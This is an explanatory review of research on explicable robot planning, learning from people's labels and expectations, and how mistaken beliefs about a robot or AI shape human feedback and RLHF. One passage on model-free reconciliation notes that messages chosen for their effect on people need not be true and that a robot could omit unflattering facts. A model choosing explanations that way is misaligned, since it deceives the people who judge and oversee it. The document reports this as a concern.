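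$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \bigl[f(y_i, x_i) + g(y_{i-1}, y_i)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The function $f$ is high when a label suits the features of its step, and $g$ is high when one label often follows the other. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the exponentials for all possible labellings, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. In the experiments, the features were the type of action and the facts true after it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robots could also use the smoothness of a movement or the distance to the nearest person.

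With a trained model, the robot can score a set of candidate plans and choose the best one. It can also use the scores while building a plan. For each possible next step, the planner finds a rough path from there to the goal, predicts the labels for the steps so far and the rough path together, and combines the labels' scores with an estimate of the remaining cost. The robot may not be able to execute the rough path, so the scores are only a guide.

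### Tests with a simulated rover and a tower of blocks

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated rover on a 4 × 4 grid. The rover had a public goal and hidden goals, which were places it had to visit without the observer knowing. A program stood in for the observer and marked an action as inexplicable if it brought the rover no closer to its public goal. After training on 1,000 plans, the model generally predicted scores between 50 and 150 per cent of the true ones, so a plan with a true score of 0.6 could receive anything from 0.3 to 0.9. That is a wide range, though Zhang and colleagues consider the model effective.

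Even rough predictions can improve a plan. The new planner's plans scored clearly higher than those of a planner that considered only cost, and they were about 7 per cent longer on average when it aimed for predictability. The experiment included only problems where the cost-only planner's predicted explicability was below 0.85, so there was always room for improvement.

In the second test, a real robot built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but people couldn't tell them apart from the light ones. The plan that took the least effort could therefore include extra moves that looked pointless. The researchers wrote and labelled plans by hand for 23 problems, all with towers of three blocks. They then turned these into about 15,000 training samples by swapping the names of the blocks.

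Thirteen people then watched videos of two plans for each of eight new problems, with towers of three to five blocks. They labelled the actions and rated from 1 to 10 how comprehensible each plan was:

| | Cheapest plan | Plan from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with a task label | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average rating | 6.92 | 9.65 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the ratings broadly agreed with the scores from the labels. However, the test problems were likely to produce odd-looking plans, so the benefit in everyday use would probably be smaller.

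The only label in this test was "building tower", so participants had to decide whether an action helped to build the tower, not whether they expected it. In Zhang and colleagues' introductory example, a robot that has to darken a room could close the blinds, switch off the lights or smash the bulbs. An observer who saw it smash the bulbs would be shocked but could easily label the action "darkening the room", and the plan would get a perfect explicability score. The delivery robot on the frozen pond would also get a perfect score, because every metre across the ice brings it closer to the door.

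### Measuring the distance from an expected plan

A more direct approach is to compare the robot's plan with one that the person expects. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, do this with three distances from earlier work on planning. The action distance is

$$\delta_A = 1 - \frac{|A \cap A^H|}{|A \cup A^H|},$$

where $A$ is the set of actions in the robot's plan and $A^H$ the set in the expected plan. It is 0 if the plans contain the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. The causal-link distance uses the same formula for links between actions, where one action makes a fact true that the next one requires. The state distance compares the facts that are true after each step. If the robot's plan has $n$ steps and the expected plan has $n' \le n$, it is

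$$\delta_S = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{n'} d(s_k, s_k^H) + n - n'\Bigr], \qquad d(s, s^H) = 1 - \frac{|s \cap s^H|}{|s \cup s^H|}.$$

Each step without a counterpart in the expected plan adds the maximum distance of 1.

One of their examples is a self-driving car that changes lanes in three small moves to the left and only then turns on its indicator. A passenger expects the indicator first. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0 even though the car has made an obvious mistake. The state distance does reflect the mistake. Suppose the only facts in a state are the car's position and whether the indicator is on. After the first step, the car has moved and its indicator is off, whereas in the expected plan it hasn't moved and its indicator is on. The two states share no facts after this step, the second or the third. After the fourth step they are identical, so the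 distance is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75$.

A person may expect any of several plans. The method uses the optimal plan in $M_R^H$ that is closest to the robot's plan. This plan is a proxy because, as Sreedharan and colleagues note in their book, nobody can know which plan a person has in mind.

To find out how much each distance matters to people, Kulkarni and colleagues ask them to mark each action in a plan as explicable or not. The plan's score is the share of actions marked explicable, and a regression learns to predict that score from the three distances. A late action can spoil a plan that looked fine until then, as when a car turns into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its indicator. The planner therefore keeps searching within a cost limit after it finds a good plan, and collects better plans as it goes.

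### The car and delivery studies

In the car study, 20 licensed drivers judged 40 simulated plans. Four drivers were assigned to each plan, and one driver skipped a plan, which left 159 ratings. The drivers also answered eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave, and a modeller used the majority answers to write $M_R^H$. For example, all 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. The modeller left out two questions on which the drivers were divided.

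In this study, the expected plans come from a written model of the average driver. The questions asked what a car "should" do, so the answers are at least as close to preferences as to expectations. The modeller could also make mistakes. The article says that most respondents thought a car at a four-way stop should go when its turn comes, but its table shows 15 of the 20 choosing to wait until the junction is clear, so either the table or the model must be wrong.

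The best regression was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 54 per cent for a linear model. Kulkarni and colleagues give no separate figure for plans outside the training data, so performance on new plans may be lower. The user test is stronger evidence. Ten people judged plans for 13 further problems, and the new method's plans scored higher than the lowest-cost plans on all 13, including seven where they had a higher cost.

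In the second study, a Fetch robot delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. It could save a trip by carrying a cup and a device together, at the risk of a spill. An expert wrote $M_R^H$ from what people usually expect of robots with this kind of body, and gave risky actions a higher cost. With only 40 training samples, the random forest accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. Nine people then rated plans for eight new problems and again scored the new method's plans higher, though all of these plans exceeded the minimum cost. Plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices scored lowest.

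These low scores may not reflect people's expectations. Someone who knows that the robot chooses plans that save trips might still mark the stacked cup as inexplicable because they don't want coffee spilled on their laptop.

### Learning which facts make a step acceptable

Labels and distances help a robot adapt its plan but not explain it. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) address this by learning how information changes people's judgements. In their example, a warehouse robot carries boxes to a chute and sometimes detours to a docking station, where it recharges and must take fragile boxes for inspection. A new employee finds the detours puzzling.

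The employee could point to the odd action and the robot could give its reason, but this may not be enough. If the robot says it is recharging and the employee wrongly believes its battery is full, the detour still won't make sense to the employee. The robot needs to know which facts would change the employee's mind.

It starts with a list of messages, each of which states a fact from its own model, such as "the box is fragile". During training, people receive some of the messages, watch the robot and mark each step as explicable or not. A step consists of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The robot learns a function $\hat{L}(s, a, s', E)$ that predicts the answer, 1 for explicable and 0 for inexplicable, once the person has received the set of messages $E$. To explain a run, it then looks for the set that minimises

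$$C(E) + \alpha \sum_i \bigl(1 - \hat{L}(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, E)\bigr),$$

where $C(E)$ is the cost of communicating the messages and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each step that still looks odd. Suppose the detour has three odd steps, each message costs 1 and $\alpha = 1$. If the robot says nothing, the total is 3. One message that makes all three steps acceptable brings it down to 1, and adding a second would raise it to 2. The robot should therefore send just the one. If $\alpha$ were below one third, it would be better to say nothing.

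This approach assumes that the order of the messages does not matter, that the user understands the terms in them, and that the people who provided the training data had similar beliefs to the user who now needs an explanation. Because $\hat{L}$ depends only on the current step, the approach also assumes that people judge each step without regard to what happened earlier, except where the robot's description of the state records it.

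### Benchmarks and a study with 38 people

Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn such a function in three grid worlds: one where a taxi picks up passengers, a building with four rooms, and the warehouse. To create a simulated user, they changed three randomly chosen details of the robot's model, such as the position of the goal or the chance of slipping. Each message corrected one detail. The simulated user marked a step as inexplicable if, in its current model, the action wasn't optimal or the result was impossible.

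The learner was a decision tree, which predicts through a series of simple questions about the step and the messages. It had 900 training examples for each simulated user in the warehouse and the four rooms, and about 220 for the taxi. The researchers repeated the test with 20 simulated users in each world and concluded that even this simple learner could easily model the effect of the messages. However, the simulated users were perfectly consistent, unlike real people.

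The researchers recruited 45 people online for the user study and showed them the warehouse robot with a full battery and a fragile box. Everyone first learned the same basic rules and took a short test, so that they would start with similar beliefs. They then watched eight runs, the first without explanation and each of the others after a new message. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing odd in the first run.

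A decision tree trained on the remaining 38 people's answers had an average cross-validation score of 0.935. A model that called every step explicable would have been right about 93 per cent of the time on one test split, because only about 7 per cent of the steps in it were inexplicable. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* also reports a precision and recall of 0.96 for that split but does not state which label they refer to. If they refer to the explicable steps, the tree correctly labelled only about half of the inexplicable ones, which are the steps that matter for explanations.

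The formal explanation of the detour contains two facts: the box is fragile, and the robot has to take fragile boxes to the station. The tree predicted that telling people the second fact would be enough. They can then infer that the box is fragile, because otherwise the robot would have no reason to go to the station. A search through a written $M_R^H$ would miss this shortcut, because it changes only the facts that the robot states and leaves the rest of the person's model unchanged.

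The tree also predicted that people would accept the robot's slips without explanation. There was little evidence for this, because few participants had seen a slip before they received a message about slipping. The slips were also harmless, as the picture of the robot only tilted for a moment. People might be less forgiving if the robot dropped the box.

When a robot chooses messages by their effect on people, nothing in the method requires the messages to be true. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this and call the method's resemblance to lying "rather troubling". *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, also warns that explanations of this kind may turn into whatever users find satisfying. Designers can prevent outright lies by allowing only messages from $M_R$, but the robot could still leave out a true fact that would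 make its behaviour look worse.

### Data, transfer and reasons

The methods require different amounts of work from experts, and none of the studies shows that a robot can take what it has learned to a completely new task:

| Method | People provide | An expert writes | Tested with people on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels | A task for each action | The list of tasks | Towers of up to five blocks after training on towers of three |
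| Plan distances | A yes or no for each action | $M_R^H$ | New problems in the same domain |
| Model-free reconciliation | A yes or no for each step, with different messages | The list of messages | The same warehouse map |

Learning from task labels requires examples of both normal and odd plans, and good examples of odd plans are hard to find. In the blocks study, the optimal plan was also the most explicable one in 19 of the 23 training problems. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that a balanced set would require sampling from all possible plans, which nobody knows how to do well. Their method needs only runs of the robot's normal policy with different sets of messages. But the tree in the user study relied on the robot's exact position on the map, so moving the station would require new labels.

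The three plan distances don't depend on any particular map, so they should be the easiest part to reuse. But Kulkarni and colleagues trained separate regressions for the car and the delivery robot, and a new domain also needs a new $M_R^H$. The advantage of a written model is that the robot can compare it with $M_R$ to explain why a plan looks odd, though the explanation is only as good as the expert's guess.

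Task labels don't record people's reasons. Suppose one customer thinks the delivery robot will slip on the ice, while another thinks the pond is private property. If both leave the crossing unlabelled, the robot learns to go round over the sand, but not what to tell them if the sand route is closed. Model-free reconciliation can help identify a person's reason by finding a message that changes their answer. If a sentence about tyres satisfies the first customer, that suggests they were worried about slipping. The robot won't find the second customer's concern unless its list of messages includes one about the pond's owner.

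All three methods also apply what they learn from groups to individuals. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into types, each with its own labelling function, and inferring a new user's type from their first few answers. They also tried a case in which a simulated person expected the robot to visit two places and kept track of which it had visited. For this they returned to conditional random fields, which predicted 80 per cent of the labels correctly.

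*EAGER Reconciling Model Discrepancies in Human Robot Teams*, a summary of a research project, lists a 2018 study by Zakershahrak and colleagues that applies explicability to joint plans, where the person's own actions also affect how the robot's behaviour looks. In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues list conditional random fields, recurrent neural networks and transformers as models that could predict the labels. None of these models can distinguish actions a person left unlabelled out of surprise from those left unlabelled out of dislike. GeReL, a later method, uses ratings to infer how a person believes actions change the world, and other researchers have replaced ratings with choices between pairs of trajectories.

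## Experiments on how beliefs about a robot shape human feedback

Researchers can separate the effect of wrong beliefs from that of dislike by changing what people believe, keeping their goal the same, and measuring whether their feedback changes. Shaheen and colleagues did this with 211 people and published the results in August 2026 at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

### Planning a route past the cliffs

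Participants planned routes for Elfie, an elf who wants to reach a cookie without falling off a cliff. Each of the 20 maps was a grid of 6 by 12 squares, with 12 to 25 holes representing cliffs. The researchers calculated the best route for each map under two sets of dynamics: stable ground, where Elfie never slips, and slippery ground, where she has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole whenever she is on a square next to it.

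The rewards are the same in both versions: −1 for each step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a fall. If the ground is slippery, a step beside a hole lowers the expected reward by about 33, so even a long detour is worth taking. The researchers chose maps on which the two best routes shared their first three steps and then diverged widely.

All participants first saw pictures of dry grass and ice. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of the two settings for the rest of the session. As a baseline, participants drew their own routes and rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two planned routes, one beside the cliffs and one away from them.

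Participants next read one of two versions of "more information", again assigned at random. The safe version began with "Relax: Stable Ground!" and described cliff edges as completely safe. The danger version began with "BE CAREFUL!" and described slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs, so Elfie could fall if she walked along an edge. Participants then rated again how likely she was to slip on a route beside the cliffs, from 1 (least likely) to 5 (most likely). This second rating was the trial's measure of their beliefs about the dynamics.

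After that, they gave feedback in three games, in random order and with five scored rounds each:

- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes for the same map, one planned for stable ground and one for slippery ground, both with some random variation.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the off-switch game, they stopped Elfie's plan by placing up to five obstacles. The route stayed the same up to the obstacle, and the planner found a new one from there.

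In the correction and off-switch games, three of the five starting routes didn't suit the ground in the pictures, which discouraged people from accepting every route.

The researchers scored all three games on one scale:

$$Y = \frac{d_{\text{stable}} + (125 - d_{\text{slippery}})}{2}.$$

Here $d_{\text{stable}}$ and $d_{\text{slippery}}$ are the average distances between the person's routes and the routes planned for each kind of ground. They are measured with dynamic time warping, which pairs up the points of two paths, even if one is longer, and adds up the distances between them. The number 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map. Someone whose routes match the stable ones exactly and are 100 away from the slippery ones scores 12.5, and the reverse case scores 112.5. A high score means the person planned as if the ground were slippery.

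### How much of the effect passed through belief

Chance decided who read which text, so a difference in feedback between the two groups that is too large to be luck must come from the text. It needn't come from a change of belief, however. Causal mediation analysis is a way to divide such an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator, and everything else. The mediator here is the second slip rating. Let $X$ be 1 for the safe text and 0 for the danger text, and let $B$ be the rating. The analysis fits two equations,

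$$B = aX + \dots, \qquad Y = bB + c'X + \dots,$$

where the dots stand for a constant, the baseline measures and, in the second equation, the order of the games. The first equation estimates how far the text moved the rating. The second compares people who read the same text but gave different ratings, and $b$ is the difference in feedback that goes with one extra unit of rating. The effect through belief is the product $ab$, and $c'$ is the direct effect, which includes every other way the text could have changed the feedback.

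Ratings and feedback are both in standard deviations in the following table, and the last row is the sum of the two rows above it:

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Text to rating ($a$) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Rating to feedback ($b$) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Effect through the rating ($ab$) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| Direct effect ($c'$) | −0.475 | −0.662 |
| Total | −1.068 | −0.989 |

People who read the safe text planned routes that were about one standard deviation bolder in both settings. A little over half of this effect passed through the rating on grass, and a third on ice. The 95 per cent interval for this indirect effect, the part that passed through the rating, runs from −0.920 to −0.292 on grass and from −0.547 to −0.149 on ice, so the indirect effect is unlikely to be zero in either setting. The difference between the settings could easily be due to chance. The indirect effect averaged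 over both settings is −0.460, with an interval from −0.649 to −0.283.

Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that these effects depended on the game, and concluded that switching from comparisons to corrections wouldn't protect a robot from mistaken beliefs. That seems fair, because the effect is clear when the games are taken together. Their stronger claim, that the effect is the same for all three, is less certain, because each setting had only about a hundred participants and the study could have missed a moderate difference between games. The order of the games did matter on ice, where people planned slightly more cautiously in the first game than in the third (0.17 standard deviations).

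### Weak points in the design

About 97 per cent of the participants were affiliated with Arizona State University, mostly as undergraduates, and their average age was 20. Randomization makes the two groups comparable, but they aren't necessarily representative of people who own delivery robots. The effect could be smaller among people who know the terrain well and pay less attention to a notice about it.

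Participants may also have planned cautious routes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling anyone which route to choose. But "Relax" and "BE CAREFUL!" are still instructions. Their tone could make a participant more cautious without making a slip seem more likely, and this added caution would be part of the direct effect, which is large.

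The direct effect may also have a less worrying explanation. A single answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of belief. The direct effect in the analysis includes any influence of belief that this measure misses, so the true effect through belief could be larger than the estimate.

Other errors would make the estimate too high. The researchers randomized the text but could only measure the rating, and people who read the same text may differ in ways that affect both their rating and their routes. A timid person may give high slip ratings and also stay far from edges, even if the rating has no influence on the routes. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) gives a condition, sequential ignorability, under which data can identify the effect through a mediator. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) explains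 that randomizing the treatment guarantees only the first of the condition's two parts. The second part requires that the researchers have measured every common cause of the mediator and the outcome, which no data can confirm. According to *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026), such common causes are often the main threat to this kind of analysis in randomized trials.

The baseline measures help account for natural timidity, since timid participants were probably timid before reading the text, but they can't account for differences in how people react to the text itself. Some participants may have played along more readily than others, both when they rated the slip and when they planned. A sensitivity analysis could show how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the result, but Shaheen and colleagues don't report one. The division of the text's effect into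 0.46 through belief and the rest could therefore be wrong, though the total effect would be unchanged.

The participants' beliefs were also very new. Elfie's world is invented, so participants had little reason to doubt what the experimenters wrote about it. The customer at the frozen pond may have feared ice for decades, and it is an open question whether such a long-held belief influences feedback in the same way as one formed a minute ago.

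Finally, participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. The researchers wanted to keep beliefs from changing during the games, and seeing the robot slip or cross safely would have changed them. They doubt that watching would always correct a mistaken belief in real use, because a cautious user may stop the robot before it tries the risky route. Participants judged only plans, and someone comparing two plans for slippery ground should consider the risk of a fall. The trial therefore can't show whether people also consider that risk when they compare recordings of completed runs, where the dynamics should no longer matter to an ideal judge.

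### Confidence in a self-driving car

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) used recordings in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, a study of people's beliefs about how capable an agent is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. Shaheen and colleagues describe the study as the closest to their own.

Imagine two recordings of a car. In one it takes a short road along a cliff, and in the other a longer road further inland. It arrives safely in both. Someone who trusts the car will prefer the cliff road, while someone who expects it to swerve next time may prefer the inland one. Dandekar and colleagues describe such a person with a policy $\pi_b$, the one the person believes the agent will follow after training. The person makes a noisily rational choice between trajectory segments, in which the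 value of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$V(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t).$$

The advantage $A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is the return the person expects if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_b$, minus the return they expect if it follows $\pi_b$ from $s$. An earlier model by Knox and colleagues has the same form but assumes people imagine an optimal agent.

Suppose that after a risky move the agent either wins 1 or loses 1, and a safe move is worth 0. A person who thinks the agent will lose 30 per cent of the time values the risky move at $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ and chooses it. If the trained agent actually loses 60 per cent of the time, the risky move is worth −0.2, and the person has taught the agent to choose the worse move.

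Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from a person's mistaken estimates in a simple setting where each state and action has its own value and the person compares single steps and chooses without noise. If the person's estimate for one action is wrong by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 2 could reduce the return by up to 20. The proof assumes a reference belief that gives each action its true value. The limit can fail under the paper's first, looser definition, which admits any belief that leads to the best policy, because a tiny error may then reverse the order of two actions whose true values are far apart.

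They also ran a simulation in a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs. The agent made random moves with a fixed probability, and a simulated labeller chose between trajectories on the assumption that this probability was 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The table gives the average return after training:

| Labeller assumes | Agent: 0 | Agent: 0.1 | Agent: 0.3 | Agent: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
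| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with a 10 per cent chance of random moves, which did better with a labeller who thought it made none. For the clumsiest agent, a labeller who assumed 10 per cent did more harm than one who assumed perfection, even though 10 per cent was closer to the truth. So it would be risky to assume that vaguely telling labellers an agent is "a bit unreliable" will improve the results.

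In the human study, participants watched pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route for the same length of time, but one car was faster and the other more careful. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. Before watching the 15 pairs, one group saw a video of the car obeying the traffic laws and overtaking safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no video.

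People who had seen the crashes chose the careful clips more often than people who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more careful of the two than the less careful. For normally distributed scores, that would be a difference of slightly under 0.6 standard deviations, about half the total effect of the texts about Elfie. The two scales aren't really comparable, but a smaller effect makes sense because everyone could see that the car in the clips was driving well. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

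The result is less solid than it seems from the $p$-value. Of 259 people, only 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed another eight to get three groups of 46. They then used only the answers that participants said they were extremely confident about. A crash video might change which answers people are confident about, so this filter could create or hide a difference between the groups.

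To check that the videos had changed beliefs, the researchers asked the two groups who had seen a video which skills the car should learn, and had GPT-4 rate how safe the car seemed from their answers. Ratings were lower for the group that saw crashes. But the study doesn't include a mediation analysis, and the crashes may also have changed people's wishes by reminding them how much they care about not crashing. The instructions may have contributed too, because they presented the choices as a way to improve the car, which encourages people to think about what it will do later.

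Even so, this is the more direct evidence that people are not ideal judges who consider only what is on the screen. None of the cars in the 15 pairs had an accident, yet people's choices depended on an accident they had seen elsewhere.

### What people infer from a few answers

People rarely see enough of a robot to judge each ability separately, so they guess most of them from a few examples. Researchers have studied these guesses in most detail with language models, where it is easy to show people one answer and ask about another.

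Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. Let $b(x)$ be the probability a person gives to a model answering question $x$ correctly, and $b(x \mid x')$ the probability after the person has seen its answer to another question, $x'$, so that the change in belief is $b(x \mid x') - b(x)$. Participants estimated $b(x)$, saw the answer to $x'$ and then revised their estimate. This produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects including law, chemistry and arithmetic.

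Most random pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to. They also trained several programs to predict which pairs would change an estimate. The best was BERT, a small language model from 2018. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, it rated the first as more likely to do so 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent).

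Vafa and colleagues then tested whether these guesses were accurate for eight models. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, as it might for medical advice, because people were too confident about questions it got wrong. The differences in the second test were small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392. Both tests also used BERT's predictions in place of real people, and all eight models are now old. A more capable robot may still be harder to judge, since a person who sees it perform a difficult task may trust it with an easy one that it can't do.

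Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that this pattern arises because people judge an AI system as they would a person, and assume that it finds the same things difficult. In their experiment with school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants nevertheless lowered their estimate of its chances by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points of difficulty, roughly half as much as they did for another person. They also lowered their opinion of it more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one. Judging AI as they would a person may be why people in the other study seldom changed their estimates, since someone who is good at mathematics is probably good at physics but not necessarily at literature.

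Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some answers misunderstood the question in a way a person might, and others were equally useless but stranger. Afterwards, 49 per cent of those who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the strange ones.

Not every study finds this effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an odd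 pattern of errors if it is easy to recognise, as it was in their experiment.

People's early beliefs about an AI system also tend to persist. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely related even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people who used one system for several tasks carried their earlier beliefs about its accuracy into each new task. Beliefs about what a system will choose may persist too. When participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) predicted GPT-4o's decisions, their predictions were closer to what people choose on average than to what the model chose. A robot may therefore have to deal with people's mistakes about its reward $r$ as well as its dynamics $T$.

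In most of these experiments, the researchers asked participants about their beliefs. They rated the chance of a slip, described what a car should learn or gave a probability that an answer would be right. BERT could predict changes in belief because its training data contained thousands of such statements. A robot that receives only choices or ratings has to infer beliefs from them, but nobody tried to infer from a person's choice of route alone whether they thought the ground was slippery. Neither the Elfie trial nor the driving study trained a reward function on its participants' feedback.

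## Inferring what a person believes about the robot's dynamics

A driver who skids off an icy bend into a ditch probably wanted to stay on the road and expected the tyres to grip. When a person's goal is this clear, a robot can use their mistakes to estimate the believed dynamics $T^H$. This is much harder if the robot must also infer the goal from the same actions or ratings.

### When the robot knows the person's goal

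Suppose the customer at the frozen pond steers the delivery robot by remote control. The robot knows that the customer shares its reward function and chooses noisily rationally with $\beta = 0.1$, but it doesn't know $p$, the slip probability the customer has in mind. To the customer, the ice route is worth $97 - 100p$ and the sand route 93. If the customer takes the ice on a share $q$ of trips, then

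$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = 0.1\,(97 - 100p - 93), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.4 - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}}{10}.$$

A customer who takes the ice once in 100 trips must believe the chance of a slip is about 50 per cent, and one who takes it once in ten trips must believe it is about 26 per cent.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) extends this idea to tasks with many steps. It assumes that people choose actions that would work well if the dynamics were as they believe, even when the result looks clumsy. Ordinary methods for learning dynamics don't reveal these beliefs, because they learn from the state that followed each action, which may not be the state the person expected. The robot has to infer the beliefs from only the states and the actions the person chose in them.

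To connect actions to beliefs, the method gives every action a value $Q(s,a)$ that includes the value of what the person thinks will follow:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T^H(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a).$$

The first equation is the soft Bellman equation, called "soft" because $V$ is a smoothed version of the value of the best action. The person chooses action $a$ with probability $\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$, which is Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$. The size of the rewards therefore determines how consistent the choices are. For example, if two actions are worth 2 and 1, $V$ is 2.31 and the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time.

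Reddy and colleagues call their algorithm inverse soft Q-learning. It looks for the believed dynamics that make the person's actions as probable as possible:

$$\min_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n,\,T^H} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_i(s,a) = 0 \ \text{for all } i, s, a.$$

Here $D_i$ contains the actions the person took in task $i$, $\pi_i$ is the choice rule above, and $\delta_i(s,a)$ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. Every task has its own reward and therefore its own $Q_i$, but all tasks share one $T^H$. Without the constraint, the algorithm could use any $Q_i$ that fit the actions and would learn nothing about the dynamics. The algorithm adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum \delta_i^2$ to the objective instead of enforcing the constraint exactly. If there are infinitely many states, it checks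 the constraint on a random sample of them and assumes that the person expects each action to have a single, certain outcome.

Even when the reward is known, several versions of $T^H$ can explain the same actions. With only one task, the algorithm could infer that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target, which would make any action sensible. Reddy and colleagues prevent this in two ways. They collect actions from several tasks, since a belief that every action leads to one target won't explain the person's actions when the target is different. They also try requiring the outcome the person expects from each action to be the real outcome of some action, or a mixture of such outcomes. The algorithm can then infer that the person thinks "left" moves the robot down, but not that they think it moves the robot across the room.

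### Scrambled controls and missing inertia

The first simulation used a 7 × 7 grid in which each of the 49 squares was the target of one task. The simulated user had mixed up the four direction keys, either in the same way everywhere or differently from square to square. The algorithm had 1,000 demonstrations (recordings of the user's attempts) per task. It learned the consistent mix-up much more easily than the varying one, and its estimates improved with more tasks. The restriction on outcomes helped when the mix-up was consistent but had varying effects when it wasn't.

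In the second simulation, the user had to move a point to a target with the arrow keys. The keys changed the point's acceleration, but the user thought they set its speed directly, with no inertia, and so kept overshooting the target. The algorithm recovered all eight numbers that described this belief.

A robot that knows $T^H$ can help the user without knowing where they want to go. When the user gives the command $a^H$, the robot carries out the action whose real outcome is closest to what the user expected:

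$$a = \arg\min_{a'} \; D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(T^H(\cdot \mid s, a^H) \,\big\|\, T(\cdot \mid s, a')\bigr).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With this assistance, the simulated user moved more or less directly to the target.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave the algorithm nine tasks with known rewards. The researchers represented possible beliefs with 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters, such as engine power and game speed.

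People played as though they underestimated gravity, and often crashed. The algorithm found that a slower game would best explain their actions, and game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters. With assistance, participants landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often ($p < 0.0001$ for both). On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

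These results show that the assistance works, but they are weaker evidence about what people believed. The researchers didn't ask participants to predict how the lander would move, so they had nothing to compare the estimate with. Someone who knows how fast the lander falls but reacts too slowly will also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help most beginners whatever they believe. A third condition with an assistant that only slowed the lander down would have separated these explanations.

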